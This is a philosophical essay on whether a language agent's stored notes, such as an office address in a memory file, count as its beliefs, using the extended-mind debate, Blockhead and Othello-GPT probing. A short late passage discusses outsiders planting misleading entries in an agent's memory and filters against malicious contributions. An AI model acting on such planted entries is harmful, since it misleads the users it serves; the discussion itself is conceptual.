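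Bradley's version, as OwnYourAI reports it, replaces the language model inside an agent with a Blockhead, a lookup table that gives exactly the same outputs. The agent behaves as before, but intuitively an agent driven by a lookup table has no beliefs. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish that an agent has beliefs, so anyone who credits the original agent with them has to explain what is going on inside the language model.

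The swap also leaves the notes file unchanged. The file still contains "The user's office is on Mill Lane", the code still copies that sentence into the input, and the table has a row for that input, which leads to a label with Mill Lane on it. If somebody changes the note to "Quarry Road", the software looks up a different row and the parcel goes to Quarry Road. So the entry is readable and affects the agent's behaviour, even though nothing in the machine understands it. Smith's two clauses don't exclude this case, but he offered them as a hypothesis about what an intelligent machine must contain, not as sufficient conditions for knowledge.

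Blockhead's answers have no connection to one another. A person who believes that the office is on Mill Lane, and hears that a water main has burst there, combines the two pieces of information. Blockhead has one row for the note alone and another for the note plus the burst main, and neither row is used to produce the other. Its answers may be sensible, but it never uses the sentence in the file to reason.

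No actual language model is a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of just 20 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a model must produce most of its answers by some more compact method. That method may or may not involve representing the world, and we have to look inside the model to find out.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The model, Othello-GPT, mostly produced legal moves, though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that uses the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white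 or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model seems to have formed a representation of the board because this helped it to predict moves.

This is the sort of evidence that Bradley's challenge calls for, and it makes the comparison with Blockhead much less threatening. It is limited evidence about notes, because a model of a board game is quite different from a model of an office worker's affairs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether their dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires. They found the evidence from games only suggestive. They also note that questions about representation are mainly about the model, whereas questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot that developers build on it. An external memory store might supply some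 of the missing stability. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini seem to assume this when they doubt that a language model alone has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give evidence that a model has representations in its activations, the temporary pattern of activity while it processes a text. When the agent reads the Mill Lane note in June, the belief might therefore be that pattern rather than the note, which might only cause it.

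### Smith's two clauses and the network that reads the file

A notes file easily meets Smith's first clause, which requires readable parts, at least for the facts written in it. Some entries, such as "Same problem as last time", are hard to understand out of context, but ordinary entries are very easy to read.

The second clause, which requires those same parts to help produce the behaviour, is harder to meet. In earlier AI programs, written rules determined what a stored belief did. *Lilobot* describes a recent program built in this older style, a chatbot that plays a child so that trainees at a children's helpline can practise. It has 17 beliefs, each a statement with a strength from 0 to 1. A trained model sorts the trainee's message into a category, such as a type of question. Rules then specify how much each kind of message raises or lowers each belief, and a reasoning engine uses rules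 to select which of five desires the simulated child will pursue. A programmer can trace everything that a belief does. But the rules operate on the numbers, and the English wording of the beliefs appears to have no effect on them, so they could run exactly as before if each statement were replaced with a code such as "B7".

By contrast, an agent with a notes file relies on the wording of its notes, and no written rule determines what follows from them. The model's weights supply the knowledge of offices and parcels that connects the Mill Lane entry to a label. If "office" were replaced with "B7" throughout the notes and the user's messages, the agent could perhaps still match the two and find the address, but it could no longer use what it knows about offices.

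One can argue from this that the revival fails. McCarthy wanted the sentences to include the methods for using them, but what an agent does with an entry depends on weights that nobody can read. An unchanged file may also have different effects after the developer replaces the model. On this view, the note is like a knot in a handkerchief that reminds its owner to buy milk, while her belief that there is no milk was in her head all along.

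The comparison with the knot fails because a knot has no content of its own. The same knot could stand for milk or a dentist's appointment, and nobody can retie it to mean one rather than the other unless the owner already knows the difference. The model's weights don't contain the user's address, and if somebody edits the address in the note, the parcel goes to the new one. The information about the address therefore comes from the note, however much help the model needs to use it.

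The point about unwritten knowledge would also count against every program that uses sentences, since each needs some machinery to apply them. That machinery can't consist entirely of further sentences, because something would have to apply those as well. McCarthy's advice taker would have needed a deduction program, just as Fodor's sentences in the head need a brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related comparison when they separate an agent's readable beliefs and plans from the unreadable processes beneath them. Human planning depends on connections between neurons that nobody can interpret, yet people still have beliefs and plans. Smith's second clause requires only that the readable part have an essential role, so other parts can have one too.

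Still, a language model differs from a deduction program, which is small and general, and whose designer can prove which conclusions it will draw from a given set of sentences. A language model has an enormous amount of knowledge of its own, some of which may conflict with the file. This weakens the second premise of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, though it doesn't defeat a revival limited to the facts that the agent has written down. The code can ensure that the model receives a sentence, along with an instruction to plan in light of it. What the model then does with the sentence depends on training, so one has to test whether the sentence functions as a belief.

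Passing those tests would not show that the files are part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that they are from the start, and compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex. Fodor did not need to argue that his sentences belonged to the believer, because they were inside her head. A railway timetable is also readable, and changing a time in it changes when the passengers who rely on it turn up, but nobody concludes that the timetable is one of their beliefs.

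## What does the argument from Otto's notebook establish?

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that some written records hold their readers' beliefs, which a timetable does not do. In their example, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

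Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what memory did for her.

Clark and Chalmers rely on what Clark later called the parity principle, which holds that if we would readily count a process as part of someone's thinking if it happened in their head, then it is part of their thinking even when it happens outside it. They illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call it thinking. The principle only rules out location as a reason to deny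 that a process is cognitive, and doesn't define what makes a process cognitive.

### One step too many

Clark and Chalmers think Otto had a belief about the museum's location before he opened his notebook. The obvious objection is that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum after he looked. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later answer to critics, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and points out that we could describe Inga the same way. On that description, she believed that her memory held the address, consulted her memory, and then formed a belief about the museum. Nobody explains Inga's walk like this, because she uses her memory without thinking about it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so an explanation that mentions it every time takes "one step too many".

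*The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa 2001) rejects this appeal to simplicity. Saying that a car doesn't want to start is also simpler than describing its engine, but it is not a sound basis for a science. But Clark is also making a point about accuracy. If Otto really has no thoughts about his notebook, the longer explanation is false.

Whether the two-step account fits an agent depends on how the agent's memory is loaded. If the line about Mill Lane is in a CLAUDE.md file, which loads automatically, a belief that the address is in the file would explain nothing, because the model doesn't have to look it up. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model has to request the file, so the two-step account seems fair.

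Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote in his notebook by mistake that the museum was on 51st Street, and so walks there. Since the two men are alike inside, Clark and Chalmers conclude that their beliefs differ because their notebooks differ.

The twin case is only a thought experiment for people, but developers routinely run many agents on the same weights. If one agent's file has "Mill Lane" and another's has "Quarry Road", they will send parcels to different places even though their weights are identical. But a timetable also affects behaviour, so the case doesn't establish that the twins' beliefs differed before either had read anything.

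Clark and Chalmers wrote that the notion of belief "ought" to be used so that Otto qualifies, not that people ordinarily use it that way. They argued that a notion covering both Otto and Inga would be more unified and more useful in explanation. Their proposal should therefore be judged by what it helps to explain. They weren't equally confident in it, since a footnote to the paper lists them in order of how strongly they believed its central thesis.

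The proposal also starts from someone everybody already counts as a believer. For an agent, what the model learned in training is the closest equivalent to Inga's memory. A language model can probably place the Museum of Modern Art on 53rd Street without any notes, so an agent that sends one parcel there and another to the user's office, whose address it looks up in its notes, is like Inga with the first parcel and like Otto with the second. If the agent believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, parity is a reason to say that it also believes the office is on Mill Lane, but if it has no beliefs to begin with, parity is no reason to count its notes as beliefs.

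### Otto's four conditions

Plenty of written records aren't anyone's beliefs, so Clark and Chalmers listed the features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- When he retrieves something, he automatically endorses it, meaning that he accepts it without checking.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

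Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the fourth condition, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or through tampering with her memory. They also didn't treat the list as a strict definition. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes "Dotto", who distrusts some of his own memories. If automatic endorsement were necessary, the ones he distrusts wouldn't be memories. A commenter replied that the conditions were never meant to be necessary. This fits the 1998 paper, in which the word "belief" applies less clearly the fewer of the features are present.

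The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks, unlike brains, sit in a public space where other people can tamper with them. Clark replied that the notebook's status depends on how far Otto guards against tampering, and that it would stop being part of his mind if he grew suspicious and began to double-check his entries. This has an odd result for agents, since one trained to check its notes against other evidence would have fewer beliefs in its store than one that accepts them unchecked. People can check a belief while still holding it, so Clark's argument probably requires only that Otto trust the notebook by default.

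The fourth condition, past conscious endorsement, causes the most trouble. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, imagines Otto with a telephone and a directory service. He can always ring the operator, the number is easy to get, and he accepts whatever number he hears. Without the fourth condition, Otto already believes of every listed person that their number is the listed one, which is absurd. Adding the condition avoids this, but a conscious act in the head then decides what counts as a belief, and this restores the special status that Clark and Chalmers wanted to take away from the head. Chalmers, in the later *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, is willing to use past endorsement to limit the number of extra beliefs, and to accept any that remain as a surprising but correct result.

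An agent that can search its company's staff directory is like Otto with his telephone. If it always searches and trusts what it finds, it meets the first three conditions for believing where every employee's office is. Something like the fourth condition is needed to exclude those entries, but nobody knows whether agents do anything consciously. A substitute might be that the agent wrote the information down because it accepted it, which would include the Mill Lane note and exclude the directory. It wouldn't be enough that the agent caused the text to be there. Rupert points out that a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke, and an agent can likewise copy a whole directory into its store with one command.

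Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, apply the conditions to language agents. In their view, easy access is a property of the store, while consultation and endorsement depend on how developers set up the software around the model. In one experiment, an agent had to avoid repeating actions and had a fixed time limit for using its memory on each turn. None of its 12 actions were redundant when the store ran inside the same program, but an average of 7.2 were redundant when each answer from the store took an extra 110 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit.

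Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store eligible to be an agent's working memory. Speed matters less for standing belief. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Lucy's memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information. A slow store would threaten an agent's standing beliefs only if it made the agent stop looking things up, as it did in the experiment.

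Khan and Lipizzi's solution was to have fixed code consult the store before every action and act on the answer, which they count as endorsement by construction. This guarantees consultation, but Otto endorsed his notebook's entries by trusting what he read, and a program that obeys an entry may not involve any trust on the agent's part. Experiments are needed to show whether models consult and accept their notes when no code forces them to. Weiskopf, in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, would also test for informational integration, in which a change to one belief brings appropriate changes in related ones.

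### Part of the mind, or a tool?

Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle, but they object that Clark and Chalmers infer that the notebook is part of Otto's thinking from the fact that the two are closely connected. The metal strip in a thermostat is connected to the heater and the air, but when it expands as the room warms, the expansion doesn't spread to the whole room. Adams and Aizawa later named this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, where they joked that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

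Chalmers replies that the argument rests on parity, not coupling, and that the entry counts as a belief because it does what Inga's memory does. Clark adds that the notebook alone isn't a cognitive system, but neither is a single neuron. The appeal to parity seems to answer the charge of fallacy, because a pencil can be closely coupled to a mathematician without storing anything she later relies on as true. But it also makes the argument depend more on the claim that the entry and the memory play the same role.

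Rupert doubts that we need this claim. He contrasts extended cognition, in which the notebook is part of Otto's mind, with embedded cognition, in which Otto's mind depends very heavily on the notebook but does not include it. Both accounts predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street. The embedded account keeps the boundary of the mind that most people and psychologists already accept, so Rupert thinks we should prefer it unless the extended account explains more.

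The same choice arises for an agent, and editing its notes won't settle it. But Rupert's preference for the established view is less persuasive here because there is no established view of where an agent's mind ends.

### Borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa have a second objection, which would apply even if the notebook were wired into Otto's skull. They hold that cognition has to involve underived content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions or interpretation. The words "53rd Street" mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, whereas a state of Inga's brain can be about 53rd Street without any such convention. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Otto's notes have only this derived kind of meaning, so Adams and Aizawa conclude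 that they can't be beliefs.

Clark doubts that the distinction between derived and underived content is clear, but he argues that the case of Otto holds up even if we accept it. Mathematicians use overlapping circles by convention to represent sets with members in common, yet someone can picture the circles and reason with them in her head. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back later. He thinks we wouldn't hesitate to call that memory. In his view, we can reasonably require only that stored symbols connect with states that have underived content when the symbols are used, and the symbols in Otto's notebook do so when he reads them.

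Adams and Aizawa answer that Clark confuses how circles on paper get their content with how a mental image of them does. The circles stand for sets by convention, but the image may get its content in some other way, even if nobody would have had it without the convention, just as nobody pictured cars before there were cars. Adams and Aizawa grant that a cognitive state needn't consist entirely of parts with underived content. Chalmers instead says that what a brain stores also gets its content from something else, its relations to conscious states. The Martians look like the harder case for Adams and Aizawa, since the Martians' memories are pictures of conventional symbols.

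Clark's answer works for Otto because Otto's brain supplies the underived content. An agent's notes are read only by a language model, and all of the model's content may be derived too. Adams and Aizawa anticipated this problem in 2001, when they wrote that even a computer running the exact program of the human mind would lack cognition unless its states met the conditions for underived content.

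Philosophers disagree about whether language models meet these conditions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model's words have no meaning because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. By contrast, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports Mollo and Millière's argument that training a model on people's judgements of its answers supplies a standard from outside the text, which may give the model's states the function of tracking the world. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), considers the model's words rather than its states. He applies a theory on which a sentence has truth conditions if it does its job by mapping onto the world. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that meaningful words wouldn't show that the model has a mind; a timetable,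 for example, can be true or false without having one.

If this objection succeeds, it would rule out the agent's occurrent belief in June, when it reads that the office is on Mill Lane, as well as its standing belief in April. The objection is therefore not specific to notes. Someone who grants that the agent believes the address while reading it has already granted that the model has states with the right sort of content, or that the agent can have beliefs without them. Clark's answer for Otto can then also be given for the agent.

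### Is human memory the standard?

Rupert's most detailed argument is that notebooks lack the traits psychologists study in human memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, then a second list in which the same people have divorced and remarried. They learn the second list more slowly because the old pairs interfere. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this problem. People also remember a pair of words, such as "cow" and "ball", better if they made up the sentence that links them, but a notebook is equally reliable whoever made up the sentence. Rupert concludes that human memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that a category of "generic memory" broad enough to include both would explain very little.

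Clark accepts most of the differences but denies that they matter. He and Chalmers require only a coarse similarity, in which the information is typically trusted and guides reasoning and choice in roughly the usual ways. An alien whose memories never interfered with one another could still have beliefs. Chalmers calls the demand for a closer match human chauvinism.

Rupert's demand is reasonable for his subject, the science of human cognition. It has much less force against an agent, since nobody expects an agent's memory to obey the laws of human memory. The difference shows in one of his examples, a person who keeps track of a conversation on paper. He says he wouldn't like to talk with her, because she would constantly be flipping through pages to find what he had said. A chatbot works rather like that, because the software gives the model the text of the conversation again for each reply,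 yet people talk to chatbots without difficulty.

Language models show interference too. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models became less accurate at reporting the latest values of the items they were tracking as outdated values accumulated in the text, with accuracy falling towards zero. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted later information more than the reverse in all 39 models it tested, the opposite of the usual human pattern. So if an agent has both Mill Lane and Quarry Road in its context, the old address might interfere with the new one, as the old marriages did for Rupert's subjects. But this interference happens while the model is reading, and the two entries have no effect on each other on the disk.

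A version of Rupert's demand still holds. Calling both a note and a fact learned in training "beliefs" is useful only if the agent treats them in broadly similar ways. If it relied on one and routinely ignored the other, using the same word for both would obscure an important difference in how the agent uses them.

Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that Clark and Chalmers make Otto's notebook look like memory by first treating Inga's memory as a notebook, with an entry already there to be read. He favours the view that remembering is something a person does, and needn't involve fetching an item from storage. If people sometimes seem to consult an inner record, they may have picked up the habit from using real ones.

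Clark had already answered a similar worry from Terry Dartnall. He agreed that human memory is active and people partly reconstruct what they recall, but he held that only the role the information plays once retrieved matters. He also pointed out that many researchers had for years thought of the mind as a store of text and rules, and none of them inferred that people couldn't think. This is a fair defence of the claim that a thing with a static store could have beliefs, but it gives less support to the comparison with Inga. If Loader is right, there may be nothing in Inga that corresponds to Otto's entry while she isn't thinking about the museum.

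An agent does have a store, so Loader's point wouldn't make it wrong to describe the agent that way. Clark conceded that the entries in Otto's notebook don't reorganise themselves or merge while it is shut, but some agents' stores do change between uses. OpenAI's "dreaming", for example, makes much the same kinds of changes to ChatGPT's memories. But Loader's view would have the curious result that the agent could hold an explicit belief that the office is on Mill Lane while the office worker herself held none, because her belief wouldn't consist in having a stored sentence.

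### Reading and remembering

Unlike Inga, Otto has to look at his notebook. Clark and Chalmers first replied that Otto and his notebook form a single system, so information passing between them isn't perception. The remaining difference is that Otto has a visual experience when he retrieves the address. They compared him to the robot in the film *The Terminator*, which sees its memories displayed but still remembers them.

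Chalmers now considers part of that reply a stretch, since Otto obviously does see his notebook. He has redefined the thesis as the claim that a mind can extend into the world through perception and action. He did so because of Clark's example of Diva, a woman who loses the ability to do division and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head, connected directly to her brain. Even Adams, Aizawa and Rupert accept that such a circuit could be part of her thinking, so the dispute must be about things that a person reaches through her senses.

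Chalmers thinks the strongest objection to his own view is that the mind is whatever lies between perception and action, which would exclude Otto's notebook but include Diva's circuit. He doesn't think the objection is decisive. His best reply is to reject that boundary, even though this means revising how we think about minds, because extended beliefs can explain a person's actions much as ordinary beliefs do.

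It is hard to say where the boundary would fall in an agent. As far as anyone knows, a language model has no separate perceptual experience of reading its notes. The software turns a note, a user's message and a stranger's email into the same kind of input, so the contrast between Otto's looking and Inga's remembering has no obvious counterpart. If all input to the model counts as perception, the agent perceives even what it wrote a minute ago, and very little between perception and action is left to count as its mind.

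If instead only input from outside the whole program counts as perception, a note that fixed code copies into the context window resembles Diva's circuit more than Otto's notebook. Chalmers's strongest objection then no longer applies to the note, though Adams and Aizawa would still ask where its meaning came from. A file that the model has to request is closer to Otto turning a page. Choosing between these descriptions requires deciding whether the agent is the language model alone or the model together with its software and files.

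## Whose beliefs would the stored sentences be?

Even if the Mill Lane note did everything that a belief does, something would have to be the believer. There are at least four candidates:

- the trained model, which is the same for every user
- one running conversation, meaning the model as it works through a single exchange
- the agent, made up of the model, the software around it and the store
- the person or team that owns the files

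For the model, the store is external in the way that Otto's notebook is. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) separates techniques that change a model's weights from those that change only its context, and keeping notes changes only the context. The model itself did not change when the office worker gave her address. Anyone who wants to credit the model with a standing belief about Mill Lane therefore needs Clark and Chalmers's whole argument and has to answer their critics.

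The store is a component of the agent, so the agent's beliefs don't have to extend beyond it to include the stored sentences. The note is inside the agent as Inga's memory is inside Inga. Clark and Chalmers reached a similar view of Otto, whom they regarded as a biological organism coupled with outside resources, after first arguing that the notebook held his beliefs. Some engineers start by counting the memory as part of the agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), for example, treats an agent's identity, memory and code as the agent, and allows the model and the server to change.

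### How much the choice settles

Counting the store as part of the agent answers the objections about location. Rupert's view that Otto's mind depends on the notebook without including it doesn't obviously apply to a note already inside the believer. But counting it this way can't establish that the note works as a belief, or that anything in the agent has underived content.

Defining an agent to include its store does not make the agent believe what the store contains. Somebody could define a "traveller" as a passenger together with a railway timetable, but nobody would conclude that the traveller believes every departure time in it. There has to be some reason to count the store as part of the agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an approach from the philosopher Derek Shiller that starts from a pattern of functioning and uses it to determine which physical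 parts are included. In the parcel case, the pattern is learning an address in March and using it in June, which the model alone did not do. The passenger and the timetable form a pattern too, but a passenger who loses the timetable still remembers her own past, whereas an agent that loses its store keeps the model's general knowledge but loses everything it has learned since training.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, discuss a case where the choice of subject matters a good deal. Their system, "Digital Andy", answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the 20 paragraphs or 5 longer sections most similar to it and sends them to GPT-3.5 with the question. Smart and his co-authors asked whether Digital Andy has an extended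 memory like Otto's, and for this purpose they took the language model to be the subject.

One difficulty was that GPT-3.5 could answer some of the questions reasonably well without the database, presumably because its training data included Clark's ideas. They replied that Inga might also carry a notebook, and that if she really used it, it would still guide her even though she remembered the address. The problem doesn't arise for private information like the office worker's address, which no model would have learned in training.

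Smart and colleagues found it harder to settle who does the looking up. Otto opens his notebook himself, but in Digital Andy the app runs the search and gives the model whatever it finds, so one could equally say that the model is part of the app's extended machinery. They therefore concluded that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that not all of them give the problem the same weight. The problem wouldn't affect systems in which the model decides when to search.

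This test ranks agents' notes oddly. A CLAUDE.md file, which fixed code loads automatically, would fail it, while a file that the model requests would pass. Yet automatic loading made a note seem more like Inga's memory and less like something looked up. Facts often come to Inga unbidden, and nobody thinks this makes them any less her beliefs. If the subject is the whole agent, the problem disappears, because the software that fetches the note is part of the agent. So the difficulty seems to be more a reason to doubt that the model is the right subject than a reason to doubt that the note is a belief.

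### Two agents with the same weights

Two agents run on the same weights, but one has Mill Lane in its file as the office's address and the other has Quarry Road. Each gives the address in its own file and labels parcels with it. If the believer is the model they share, it believes both addresses or neither.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers also rejects the model as what people talk to. Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons. A model is an abstract object that needn't be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between contexts for one set of beliefs to fit. The two agents are a small example of this last problem. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because one processor can handle both agents' requests at once, and successive steps of a single conversation can run in different cities.

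The agent made of model, software and store is a much better candidate for the believer, since each agent then has one address and acts on it. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes a sharper contrast between a main agent, which can write to lasting files, and a subagent, a helper with the same weights that can't retain its experiences. It compares them to different types of cell with the same genome. If the main agent sends such a helper to print a label and doesn't pass on the note, the helper has no address to print, and it would be strange to say that it believed the office was on Mill Lane.

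Perhaps each conversation forms its own belief when the model reads the note, and nothing held the belief before then. This possibility makes the running conversation the most serious alternative to the agent as the holder of the belief.

### Chalmers on conversations

Chalmers sets aside whether language models really believe anything. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if an observer could suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him admitting that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. Congdon complains that this dilutes any claim about language models. Because the definition mentions only behaviour, a quasi-belief also needn't be explicit. But one still has to decide which thing has the quasi-beliefs, and Chalmers's answer is directly relevant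 to memory stores.

Chalmers's answer is a "thread", a series of stages linked by what he calls, roughly, a "memory" relation. Each stage receives the text of the conversation so far. Several machines may take turns processing one conversation, and so may several models, if the service sends harder questions to a different one. Stored text therefore already plays a large part in his account, because it makes the later stages continue the earlier ones.

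However, the Mill Lane case involves two threads. The June conversation received only one sentence from the March conversation, not its history, so by Chalmers's definition it was a new thread. Neither thread was running in April, so on a strict reading the note had no believer during the months in question.

One could loosen the relation so that passing on a note is enough. This would be in the spirit of Chalmers's view, since he sympathises with psychological accounts of identity, on which someone persists through links such as memory. It would also suit a feature Willison (2025) reported, which lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. But a store can supply ten conversations at once, so the loosened relation would produce a branching tree instead of a thread. The branches would share the store and the software that reads it, so it seems simpler to say that the agent is the believer.

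Jonathan Birch, by contrast, denies that even one conversation has a lasting participant. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor passes a full transcript to the next, but this doesn't make them the same doctor. On this view, the Mill Lane note is a message from one reader to another, and the reader in June believed nothing about the office until the message arrived.

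The essay replies that doctors have different brains and different experiences outside work, whereas successive runs of a model share their weights and see only the text. This is a fair point about similarity, but two identical readers are still two readers. A better reply might be that the practice, as well as the doctors, is a candidate for holding the beliefs. If a patient's allergy is in the file and any doctor on duty would act on it, people readily say that the practice knows about the allergy. They may be speaking loosely, but the practice, with its doctors and files, corresponds to the agent with its store.

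Beckmann and Butlin think Birch underestimates how much continuity there is within a conversation. A model carries forward internal representations that the transcript doesn't contain. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line. If another model took over partway through, it would have to build its own representations from the text and might settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings a change of mind, and that a single model at work on a single conversation is a better candidate than Chalmers's thread. (They also take seriously the idea that minds belong to personas, the stable characters that models adopt.)

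But those representations don't last from March to June, even if the model stays the same. The argument is a good one about occurrent beliefs, because it concerns what is active while a model runs. It doesn't show that there is a standing belief, and it suggests that there may not be one.

### Shared and transferred stores

Several agents can also use one store. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a memory service that lets every agent connected to a store read what the others write there. Suppose two agents share the Mill Lane entry, and one of them hears about the move and changes it to Quarry Road. The other will then send its parcels to Quarry Road too. If the entry was a belief of both agents, the second has changed its mind without learning anything, which doesn't happen to people.

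It is less strange if the two agents are one believer that can do two things at once. Whether that is plausible depends on what else they share. Agents that have separate goals and private notes, and share only an address file, look like two people with one notebook. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why one person's mind couldn't partly consist of another's, as in a very interdependent couple, so they could allow a single entry to be a belief of both agents. Agents connected to Spark keep no lasting records of their own, which makes them look more like one believer, at least when they also run on the same model and have the same instructions.

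Spark can also produce entries that none of its agents wrote. Its software continually prunes entries, reconciles conflicts, and derives new entries from groups of related ones. If an entry produced this way is a belief at all, it is easier to attribute to the whole system than to any agent that hasn't read it.

Tablan and his co-authors used simulated customers of a bank to test what happens when the store stays the same and the model changes. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built a store of lessons, receiving the correct solution after every failure, and then each model worked from the other's store. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points over its rate with no memory, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6. Sonnet had gained about 15 points from its own store, even though that store started empty. Mistral's lessons may have been worse, or they may have suited Sonnet less well. The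 lessons were mostly rules about what to do in a given situation, so they were closer to instructions than the Mill Lane note is.

*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) likewise found that memory from another model was often better than none, though in several settings it was less useful than a model's own. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that using another model's memory can leave a model worse off than having no memory, because the notes contain the habits of the model that wrote them as well as its knowledge.

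A plain address should survive the move to a new model better than a habit would. But a belief is more than a sentence, and its role can change even when the wording doesn't. If the old model relied on the note to post parcels, and the new one always asks the user to confirm the address first, the belief may not have survived even though the file did. Birch's comparison also fits this case better, because the new model really does have a different "brain".

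Copying an agent's memory is less of a puzzle for belief than for identity. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* raises the question of whether two processes with copies of the same memory are both the original. We can say what each process believes without answering that question, because two agents can believe the same thing. They can also come to disagree if somebody edits one of the copies.

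### Who wrote the entry?

If an agent's nearest equivalent to Otto's past endorsement is having written something down because it accepted it, the agent's own notes are the best candidates for its beliefs. But *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) describes a version of ChatGPT's memory in which a user could tell the model to remember something, and the model would write the note. In such cases, the model may be following the user's instruction without accepting what it writes.

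When a programming team writes "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" in a CLAUDE.md file, the sentence expresses the team's belief. The agent hasn't accepted it before the first session. After the agent has worked in that folder for a month without changing the line, the case for calling it the agent's belief too is stronger.

The owners might also hold beliefs through the file. Clark and Chalmers suggested that a person's beliefs could be embodied in a secretary or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and access. Suppose the office worker tells the agent her accountant's address, forgets it, and asks the agent whenever she needs it. That entry could be her belief as well as the agent's. She doesn't rely on the Mill Lane entry in this way, because she knows where her office is. Legal ownership of the file makes no difference, just as it wouldn't matter if Otto's notebook belonged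 to a hospital.

An outside document can strongly affect an agent that has not accepted any of its contents beforehand. *Memorix* (2026) counts outside documentation as part of agent memory, and notes that the version of a document an agent reads often determines which version of a programming interface it uses. Before the agent reads the document, any beliefs the document expresses are its author's.

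An outsider may plant entries in an agent's memory to mislead it. Clark and Chalmers considered a similar case when they asked whether Otto believes the new information after somebody tampers with his notebook. They declined to give a general answer, but in a footnote they mentioned two ways to treat a belief's history. If history is ignored and only his present dispositions count, Otto believes the planted address before he reads it. If history has some weight, but less than present features, it is at least less clear that he believes the address, though he is still misled when he reads it.

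The case for ignoring history is stronger for agents than for Otto because, as far as anyone knows, a language model didn't consciously endorse anything it learned in training. If past endorsement were essential, neither the planted note nor the model's knowledge that Paris is in France would count as a belief. People also pick up many childhood beliefs without considering them. But if history doesn't matter, an outsider can give an agent a belief by editing a file the agent hasn't opened. The contents of the whole staff directory would also count as the agent's beliefs, provided the agent would look things up in it and trust what it found.

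A middle course is to ask how the agent treats entries from different sources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should weigh where a memory came from, and treat its own observations differently from the claims of an untrusted agent. Such an agent would treat a sentence it could trace to a stranger as a report to check, so the sentence wouldn't be a belief even on the view that ignores history. Spark does some of this weighing earlier, with filters that reject malicious or low-value contributions before they enter the store. Those filters are part of how the believer decides what to accept only if the believer is the whole system rather than the language model alone.

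## Do agents consult their notes and act on what the notes say?

Researchers can test whether an entry affects an agent by changing the entry, keeping everything else the same, and running the task again. They can delete the entry, scramble it, replace it with an unrelated one, or edit it, as in the example of changing "Mill Lane" to "Quarry Road". They need to run each version several times because a model can respond differently to the same text. This is a fairly direct test of Smith's second clause, which requires the readable part to help produce the behaviour.

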